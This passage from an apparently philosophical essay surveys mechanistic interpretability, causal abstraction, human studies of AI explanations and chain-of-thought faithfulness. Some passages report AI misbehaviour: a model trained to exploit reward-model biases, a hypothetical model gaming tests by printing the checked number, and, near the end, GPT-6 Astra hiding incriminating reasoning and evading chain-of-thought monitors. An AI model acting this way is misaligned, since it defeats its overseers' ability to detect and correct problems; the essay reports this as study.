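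The example shows that an imperfect explanation can lead scientists to a good hypothesis. But the evidence for the hypothesis came from measuring tissue, so it would have been just as strong if the explanation had misdescribed the network. Oh admits that he relies on one case and leaves out generative models, such as those that write text.

Other philosophers think people can do without much of this detail if they have good reasons to trust a model. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) presents a theory called computational reliabilism. According to Oh, an earlier version holds that scientists can be justified in believing a model's outputs if its methods are reliable, as shown by its technical soundness, its place in scientific practice and its acceptance by other scientists. Like Savitz's defence of black boxes, the theory is about when to believe a result. A person could have good reasons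 to trust *deep patient* without understanding schizophrenia any better.

Creel argues that if a good causal explanation has to identify a mechanism, people need access to the parts of a system and the relations between them, not just its inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide this access by finding the internal parts and steps a network uses to compute its outputs, often as sets of connected components called circuits. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook defended this approach in a 2024 paper. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", because researchers have many results but little agreement about how to interpret them.

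### How networks differ from diseases

DiMarco warns that people who learn the steps between a cause and a disease can misjudge how widely the relationship holds. She doesn't discuss neural networks, and two of her reasons are much weaker for them.

Epidemiologists often piece a causal chain together from separate studies, for example by joining a link found in Chicago to another found in rats. Researchers can record every neuron in a neural network while it processes a single photograph, so they don't have to combine links from different studies.

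A chain may also leave out other pathways. Researchers can run a network both with and without a change, whereas nobody can observe the same patient with and without the cholesterol drug at the same moment. They can save a neuron's activation from one input, then put it into the network while it processes another. This lets them measure Weinberger's direct and indirect effects in a single case. If they change the input but hold the neurons in their chain at their earlier values, and the output still changes, some other pathway must be responsible.

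Even when every number in a network is known, it is hard to choose a good description of it. Each layer is an intermediate cause, because overwriting its activations can change the output. But an explanation that listed the layers in order would explain almost nothing, even though it would be true, like Franklin-Hall's division of a neuron into four chunks. Researchers can also describe single neurons without explaining how the network works, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor when they studied its transistors instead of its registers.

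Researchers also have to choose which inputs to test. Suppose someone studies the staircase network only when the upstairs switch is down. Removing h₂ never changes the output, so they conclude that it does nothing and that the light is on whenever the downstairs switch is up. All their measurements are correct, but they are wrong about what happens when both switches are up. They could find the mistake by trying all four inputs, but a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than 10¹²⁰, which is too many to test.

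People could therefore overestimate how widely a finding about a network holds, even after measuring all the links together. Jonas and Kording had complete data, but only from three games starting up. The ease of experimenting on a network could make this mistake more tempting, because a result that repeats perfectly on the chosen inputs looks secure.

A hospital that wants to use *deep patient* should test it on its own patients' past records, just as an official should look for studies of cities like hers. The test provides black-box evidence, which can reveal little about kinds of patient who rarely appear in the records. For those patients, the hospital might be able to anticipate the network's errors only by knowing what the network relies on.

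## Whether mechanisms found inside neural networks hold beyond the cases studied

Looking inside *deep patient* would help a hospital anticipate the model's errors on unfamiliar patients only if a mechanism found by studying some inputs also operates on others. DiMarco raises this problem about diseases, and applying it to networks extends her argument.

### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

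Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give one of the fullest philosophical defences of looking inside neural networks. They think most research on explaining AI goes case by case. A method such as LIME can show one audience which features mattered to one decision, but not how the whole network turns inputs into outputs, so it is little help in predicting what the network will do in a new situation. Testing doesn't solve this problem, because there are too many possible inputs. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a large network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour down into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform each one, and checking the result by altering or rebuilding those parts.

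Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had given no reason to expect this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and gives reason to expect it with other labels. This would be better evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict failures if the neurons had been found before the mistake, but Kästner and Crook describe them as explaining a failure that people already knew about.

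The main example from Chris Olah and his colleagues is stronger. They studied neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced the connections back to the input and found that early layers detect simple edges, which later layers combine into lines and then curves. To check whether the neurons were instead detecting particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to all of them. One of the researchers then used the explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. The explanation takes only a few sentences, although the circuit involves more than 50,000 weights.

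*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) extends the case to language models. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder to find better units. This separate network rewrites activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. One layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who worked blind found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

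Rabiza suspects that small, local mechanisms may be the best that researchers can hope to find. The curve detectors are in the fifth layer of a 22-layer network, and the Anthropic model had only one layer, while GPT-3 has 96. Kästner and Crook expect findings to transfer between networks, partly because developers increasingly use similar designs. But two networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, so researchers would have to check whether each finding transfers.

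### How researchers find a circuit

In the basic experiment, researchers replace an activation with one saved from another input and check whether the output changes. If it does, the activation is an intermediate cause in Woodward's sense. By repeating this for many parts of the network, researchers can work out which ones carry the relevant information and how they are connected.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have stored a similar sentence from its training text.

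To get a hypothesis, the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced part of the model with a more readable substitute, made of 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced "Austin". The resulting diagram contained both steps. But the substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so they had to test the diagram on the model itself.

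Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the features for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that lead the model to name a capital left the Texas features largely unchanged, but it then gave an answer that wasn't a capital. For the swap, the researchers found the features for California that are active when the sentence mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. When they activated these features on the Dallas sentence and suppressed the ones for Texas, the model answered "Sacramento".

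This is good evidence that the Texas features are an intermediate cause. We could have predicted "Sacramento" in advance from the two steps, but would have had no reason to expect it if the model had only stored a sentence about Dallas.

The diagram also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step chain. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways operating in almost every prompt they studied. DiMarco's warning that a chain may leave out other pathways therefore applies to networks as well, though researchers have a better chance of finding the missing pathways there.

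The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these describe only a small fraction of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues call the examples existence proofs, meaning each shows a mechanism at work in a particular context. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

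Their work on poetry shows how hard it is to tell whether a mechanism holds beyond the cases studied. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words were sometimes active before the second line began, and changing these features changed the line. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. The model may write the other half differently, or the method may have missed the features, so nobody yet knows how widely the mechanism holds.

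### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

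Three steps are enough for this task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Give the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form a circuit that carries out these steps. An attention head is a part of the model that moves information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the circuit detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

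The researchers found the name movers using path patching, a refined kind of swap. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they put one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the head's direct route to the answer. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head mattered. Next, they looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and worked backwards from there.

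They also checked whether name movers copy names in general. They simulated a name mover reading a name, and in over 95 percent of samples that name was among the five words the head promoted most. The figure for an average head was under 20 percent. This is a useful test of stability because it covers the head's behavior across many names.

The circuit failed the hardest of the tests that Wang and colleagues set for it. They built all their sentences from 15 templates. They also studied only the attention heads, although the model can't do the task if researchers disable all but the first of its other processing layers.

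### Backup parts and multiple pathways

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name only when researchers disable the usual name movers. Wang and colleagues call them backup name movers. These backup heads can make simple experiments misleading.

In an invented example, the usual name movers give "Mary" a 3-point lead over "John", and the backups would give her a 2-point lead if the usual ones were disabled. Disabling the usual name movers cuts the lead from 3 to 2, so they seem to contribute only 1 point. Disabling only the backups changes nothing, so they seem to do nothing. Disabling both groups removes the whole lead. A researcher who tested one group at a time would therefore misjudge both. Path patching avoids underestimating the usual name movers because it holds the other heads' activations fixed, which keeps the backups from responding.

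The backups resemble the second pathway in DiMarco's argument, because someone who knew only about the usual name movers would expect the model to fail without them, and would underestimate the range of conditions in which it gets the right answer. Smoking seems to cause oxidative damage at the same time as BPDE damage, so researchers can look for both in an ordinary smoker. But the backups don't copy the name in an ordinary run of the model, so even a complete record of every activation in that run wouldn't show that they could.

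Weak pathways can matter too. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The pathway through features for the biases was weak, and several others promoted chocolate more strongly, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Anyone who ignored the weak pathway would have missed an effective way to change the answer.

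### The same circuit on changed prompts

The three steps ought to fail if both names occur twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to". Removing every repeated name would leave no name to output. Nainani and colleagues tried variations of this kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and found that the circuit still worked, with all the same heads and some additional connections into them.

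The circuit held in more cases than the three-step description predicted, so researchers who trusted that description would have underestimated the circuit's stability, even though they had identified the right heads. The error came from describing too narrowly what the heads did, whereas DiMarco attributes such errors to people overlooking other pathways.

The three steps also can't explain why the model sometimes gets a sentence of the original kind wrong, because they give the right answer to every one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study failure, and reports that GPT-2 small answered 79.7 percent of prompts correctly. This is lower than the 99.3 percent Wang and colleagues reported, probably because they asked only which of the two names the model preferred, whereas here the model had to produce the right word. If knowing the circuit let people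 predict which prompts the model would get wrong, that would be much better evidence of its practical value than another explanation of the successes.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, a different one might too. The staircase light described earlier is on when exactly one switch is up. A network could work this out by checking whether at least one switch is up and whether both are. It could instead check whether only the downstairs switch is up and whether only the upstairs one is.

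| Switches that are up | At least one? | Both? | Only downstairs? | Only upstairs? | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | no | no | off |
| downstairs | yes | no | yes | no | on |
| upstairs | yes | no | no | yes | on |
| both | yes | yes | no | no | off |

Both methods give the right answer in every row, but they use different intermediate causes. The first method is the correct explanation of the three-neuron network given earlier, because h₁ checks for at least one switch and h₂ checks for both. When a network has more neurons than it needs, it can be impossible to choose between the two explanations.

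Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on this same problem. It had only two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output, so they could check every possible circuit. They ran each part of the network that connected the inputs to the output, with everything else deleted. Eighty-five of these parts gave the right answers by themselves.

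Next they tried to work out what the neurons in each circuit were doing by going through it layer by layer and listing every logical operation, such as "at least one" or "both", that matched a neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the problem and searching the network for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to swaps exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways of fitting them to the network.

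Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several problems at once reduced the number, but adding problems beyond about four didn't reduce it further. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't check the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that did those layers' part of the job.

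These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, since circuits in such a small network must share many neurons. Méloux and colleagues also admit that their networks are very different from large language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

People may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that several might serve equally well if people only want to predict or control a network, and De Regt would probably be sympathetic. This is a good answer for the staircase light, because it has only four combinations of switches and all 85 circuits get them right.

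Agreement between two circuits is less convincing when researchers have tested only some of the inputs. Two circuits that agree on every handwritten digit in the training set might disagree about a badly smudged one, and the evidence so far would give no reason to trust either. Agreement would not always be enough for control either, because an engineer who disabled one circuit to remove a behaviour might leave another that could produce it.

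### A translation that fits almost any algorithm

Researchers who start from an algorithm usually need a way to translate between its steps and the network's activations. They call an algorithm a causal abstraction of the network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm meets this requirement if the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

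Their version of the name task uses a simple algorithm. It first records whether the person giving something is the first or the second of the two people named, and then answers with the other one. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is second, so the answer is "Mary". To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers do the following:

1. Run the network on this sentence and on another in which the giver is first. Save the activations at one layer, h for the first sentence and h′ for the second.
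2. Translate both into a new set of variables, φ(h) and φ(h′), some of which are supposed to record the giver's position.
3. Copy those variables from φ(h′) into φ(h).
4. Translate the result back into activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the answer is now "John", as the algorithm implies.

The score is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. A computer program adjusts φ to maximize the score, and researchers then measure the score on examples the program hasn't used.

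Sutter and colleagues prove that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some φ gives a perfect score. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. They also assume that every layer has activations that would lead to each possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

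The reason is roughly that every input produces distinct activations, so φ can map each input's activations to whatever labels the algorithm requires. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return activations that produce the algorithm's answer, because such activations always exist. With enough freedom, φ becomes a huge lookup table, and the algorithm fits perfectly only because it is built into the translation.

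They tested this on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable numbers. A flexible φ scored 100 percent on the name task even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also fitted the algorithm, though less well, to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In a different task, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50 percent, apparently because φ wasn't flexible enough. So researchers may fail to find a perfect translation even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

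Most researchers allow only simple translations, which only rotate the activations. Under this restriction, the score for the largest model rose roughly in line with its ability to do the task, which suggests the translations were detecting real structure in the network. But the restriction relies on networks storing information in a way that rotations can reveal, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks don't always store it that way.

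Another of their experiments suggests a better safeguard, which is to test φ on names it wasn't fitted to. They adjusted φ on sentences with one set of names, then tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and the score was low. A translation that captured how the network records the giver's position should have worked for the new names too, so the low score showed that φ had only fitted the old ones.

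Testing an explanation on new inputs brings back a problem like Steel's extrapolator's circle, because once researchers have run the network on the new names, they already know how it handles them. This is less serious for names, since researchers can quickly test a few hundred and the rest are probably similar. The problem is greater for inputs unlike any they have tried, which are the ones the hospital most needs an explanation for.

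### The dispute over usefulness

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users' harmful intentions from a language model's activations, including in kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, did this almost perfectly. Detectors built from a few of the autoencoder's features could learn the training examples but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt. The team decided to give such autoencoders lower priority.

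This result counts against the idea that readable parts automatically help people generalise. It doesn't justify ignoring the inside of a network, because the linear probe also uses activations. But the probe is closer to a black-box explanation at a smaller scale, since it connects a pattern of activations to harmful intent without describing the steps between them. It was also more stable than the detector made of features people could name.

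Researchers need to know what to look for before they can use a probe. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools like probes can often test a hypothesis, but they think finding one will usually be harder, especially as models become more capable. They say many of their own findings surprised them. This is a reasonable defence of filling in the steps as a source of ideas, even if the steps aren't a reliable guide to new cases.

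Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of well-funded work had produced little of practical value. They also argued that large networks are complex systems that may not break down into mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. They recommended starting from patterns spread across the whole network and working downwards, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop.

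Kästner and Crook had already answered a version of the point about complexity. They said researchers don't need to examine every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that an explanation can be useful without describing the lowest level of detail. They also count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. But their best evidence that simple descriptions exist is the curve detectors, which come from the early layers of an image classifier. The later evidence on complexity favours Hendrycks and Hiscott, since Lindsey and colleagues studied a much larger model and report "massive complexity" behind its responses even in simple contexts.

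The DeepMind team took a middle course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and proposed choosing a practical problem, trying the simplest method first, and judging progress by measurable results. This approach is close to DiMarco's demand that an explanation's value depend on what particular people can do with it. It also makes wishful intelligibility easier to detect, since a team that has to beat a linear probe will soon find out if its detailed explanation adds nothing.

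Safety checks are a harder case, because people want to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues hope their methods will eventually help find hidden goals or deception, but they warn that the present ones would very likely miss an important part of what a model was doing. Auditors who find a mechanism for deceiving users have a good reason not to release the model, but Lindsey and colleagues think that auditors who find nothing should become only slightly more confident that it is safe.

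## Whether people understand a model better when shown its internal steps

Even a correct account of a model's internal steps helps only people who can use it. To test whether people can, researchers have shown them how a model works and then checked how well they predict its outputs or spot its mistakes. Some researchers have also asked people how well they feel they understand the model. The results often differ between measures.

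### Pricing flats with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York, most of them with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. The simpler version used only two features:

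price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

Another version used eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the model, while others saw only which features it used and its prediction. The researchers chose flats for which the two versions gave the same prediction, with one exception, so almost any difference in people's behaviour came from the model's presentation.

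In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then priced twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People guessed the model's predictions best when they could see the numbers in the two-feature version. Those who could see the numbers in the eight-feature version did worse than the other groups, including people who saw no numbers.

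The last flat was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, about as much as it would have added for doubling the floor area, so its prediction was far too high. People who had seen the model's numbers could have worked this out, but they stayed closer to its prediction than people who hadn't, and so made worse estimates.

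Seeing the numbers in a simple model therefore helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. On ordinary flats, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complicated, hidden one. On average, they would have done better by copying the model exactly.

A second experiment with 750 people and much lower prices gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the numbers did not clearly worsen their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the flat they were pricing. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the numbers again led to worse estimates among people who weren't warned, but made no clear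 difference among those who were.

This suggests that the numbers did harm by distracting people, which is fairly easy to fix. The researchers had used the numbers to choose the strange flats, because they could see from them that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Internal detail helped the researchers because they were looking for a weakness. The participants were pricing one flat after another, and most of them probably never asked what kind of flat the model would get wrong.

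These participants were members of the public, and the simpler model consisted of only two numbers and a constant. People who build networks might make better use of internal detail, but they would also have far more of it to look through.

### The illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked whether explanations of AI make people overestimate how well they understand it, as Rozenblit and Keil found people do with zippers. Their participants imagined lending money on a website where a model predicted how likely each borrower was to default. The model combined 100 decision trees, so it was too complicated to follow directly. A method called SHAP showed how much each of a borrower's features raised or lowered the prediction from the average risk of 32 percent. For example, having three or more dependants lowered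 one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

The researchers recruited 107 people online. They first studied predictions without explanations and rated their understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.33. After exploring the SHAP explanations, they rated it at 4.75. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. Their ratings barely changed until they saw their scores, and then fell to 3.64. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

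Another 40 people did the study with a researcher watching by video. They spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations as the online group did, but answered only 2.85 questions correctly on average. They became less confident as soon as they had to write down how the model worked, like the people in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments but unlike the online group.

The explanations clearly made the online group feel that they understood the model better. But the study can't show whether the explanations helped people predict the model's behavior, because everyone who took the test had seen them. SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed by changing the inputs and measuring how the outputs change, so even a participant who understood every SHAP value would not have known what the trees did.

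### Why written reasoning need not describe the computation

Much of the newer research is about chains of thought, the readable reasoning that many language models now write out before they answer. For example, a model might be asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It might write that he runs 180 metres each time and then multiply by three. These sentences look like the intermediate causes that connect the question to the answer.

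The steps a language model writes out aren't a record of its computation. The model writes a small piece of text at a time, and the long calculation through its layers that chooses each piece doesn't appear on the page. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". The written steps can still affect the answer, because the model uses them as input for what it writes next. But it also still has the original question as input, so it can reach the answer through steps that the text leaves out.

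Researchers call reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that researchers can't observe this match directly. They look for signs of a mismatch instead.

One way to test whether a written reasoning step affects a model's answer is to change the step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or put mistakes into it in 2023, and that the models could still reach the right answer. If changing a step makes no difference to the answer, either the step wasn't a cause of the answer or the model had another way to reach it.

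Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the question and then justify it on other grounds.

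Written reasoning seems to be more faithful in models trained specifically to produce it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), James Chua and Owain Evans tested three such models with hints and found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models. But Yanda Chen and colleagues concluded in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that even these models' written reasoning isn't always faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports the same result for ordinary test questions without hints.

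An unmentioned hint resembles the second pathway in DiMarco's argument. Every written step could be true and have affected the answer, while the hint affected it too. A reader who knew only the written steps would expect the model to give the same answer without the hint, and could be wrong.

### Which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which written steps a model relies on. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote about 15 easy maths problems. They deleted one sentence and had the model regenerate a later one.

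Let M(q, s₁, …, sₙ) be the sentence that the model writes after the question q and the sentences s₁ to sₙ. An earlier sentence s is a direct cause of this next sentence if

M(q, s₁, …, sₙ) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₙ with s deleted),

where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another language model judged whether they did, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They also turned off the randomness in the models' writing, so that only the deletion could have changed the result.

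Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked one later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had affected the later sentence. As a hint, participants saw what the model wrote when that earlier sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People with a scientific background did no better than others, nor did people who often used AI. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

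The question about James's sprints shows why this was so hard. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that had already given the distance made no difference, but deleting the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. A reader would naturally guess that the model relied on the sentence giving the distance, but the distance was also in the original question, so the model could presumably get it from there. GPT-2 small's backup name movers cause the same difficulty.

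The test also measures only direct effects. In another problem, a model worked out that 4 of 20 dance students took contemporary dance, then that 16 remained, and later that 16 divided by 4 is 4. The first sentence led to the last, because the 16 came from subtracting the 4. But deleting the first sentence leaves the 16 in the text, so that sentence counts as having no influence. Participants mostly got this question right, but on others like it, someone who followed the arithmetic correctly could still choose the wrong sentence.

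The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell how a model uses its own text by reading it. It is weaker evidence that the text doesn't help them, because a reader could fail this test and still notice that a model had multiplied wrongly. The results also varied a lot between models, with participants right 37.8 percent of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent about Qwen-3.

### Judging answers with and without the steps

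In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether written reasoning helps people judge a model's answers. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were correct. Most participants couldn't solve the problems but knew enough to follow an explanation. They earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

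There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the model's answers, and the others also saw some kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
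| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this for the one-sided argument, which made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers without changing their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures suggest that the full reasoning helped, although with 25 people in each group, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

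Seeing the full reasoning seems to have helped participants most when they said they had no idea how to solve a problem. In those cases, they judged 58.9 percent of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 46.7 percent with only the answer. When participants said they already knew the solution, they did better with only the answer, at 80.0 percent compared with 63.6 percent, though few judgements can have fallen into this group.

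People's sense of understanding was much less reliable. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided argument, 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers.

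People also judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful (55.8 percent correct) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7 percent). When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 43.9 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. Confusing reasoning more often came with a wrong answer, so participants who distrusted an answer because they couldn't follow the reasoning were often right. The result therefore doesn't mean that bad explanations are better for people. It fits Ylikoski's defence of the feeling of understanding quite well, because the lack of that feeling was a better guide to whether an answer was right than the feeling itself.

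Visible steps may help more when the mistake is in the steps themselves. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people check GPT-5 solutions, some of which contained an error the researchers had planted. Each participant saw the same problem worked out in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the planted error 95.5 percent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 percent of the correct solutions. With the answer-only format, they found it 60.0 percent of the time, but Lim and colleagues warn that this format suits the test poorly because it contains hardly any reasoning in which to locate an error.

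The comparison between the other formats is more informative. The most popular format, which 26 percent of participants liked best, set out a plan before carrying it out. But participants found only 57.1 percent of the planted errors in it and reported errors in 19.2 percent of the correct solutions. In another popular format, which broke the problem into smaller problems, they found 90.5 percent of the errors but reported an error in 20.8 percent of the correct solutions, the most for any format. More participants rated this format best for locating errors than any other. This looks like wishful intelligibility, since participants overestimated how much the added structure would help them. Everyone saw six versions of the same problem, so a correct version may have helped them spot the error in a faulty one. A person using a model normally couldn't make that comparison.

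A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered most of the reasoning.

| Change to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
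| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Removing a step also lowered people's average agreement with the model's verdict only slightly, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the model followed agreement closely, so people seem to have trusted it mainly when they liked its conclusion. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made them less likely to report errors but didn't clearly change how much they trusted it.

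Missing steps were also the most common fault in the untampered model reasoning that Park and colleagues examined. A chain of thought with a gap is still a black-box explanation of the missing part, but most readers don't notice the gap. The school course in which students practised looking for black boxes suggests that people can get better at noticing them.

### Reading the steps to catch problems

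Written reasoning can also be useful to someone who doesn't understand the computation at all. Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a program, and the model writes that the tests check only the final number, so it will just print that number. She now knows not to accept the repair, even though the text leaves out almost everything about the network's computation.

Monitorability is how well someone can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning. It differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* describes research showing that models can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor, because they leave important factors out of what they write.

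In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, argued for monitoring the reasoning that AI systems write out. According to Gizmodo, they called this reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor the systems. OpenAI has also said that monitoring it helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models. People can get this practical benefit from text that explains very little, although the claim that monitoring helped comes from the company itself.

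Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning now looks fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company still monitors Astra's reasoning as an extra safeguard, but it also wants ways to audit models that don't depend on their reasoning alone.

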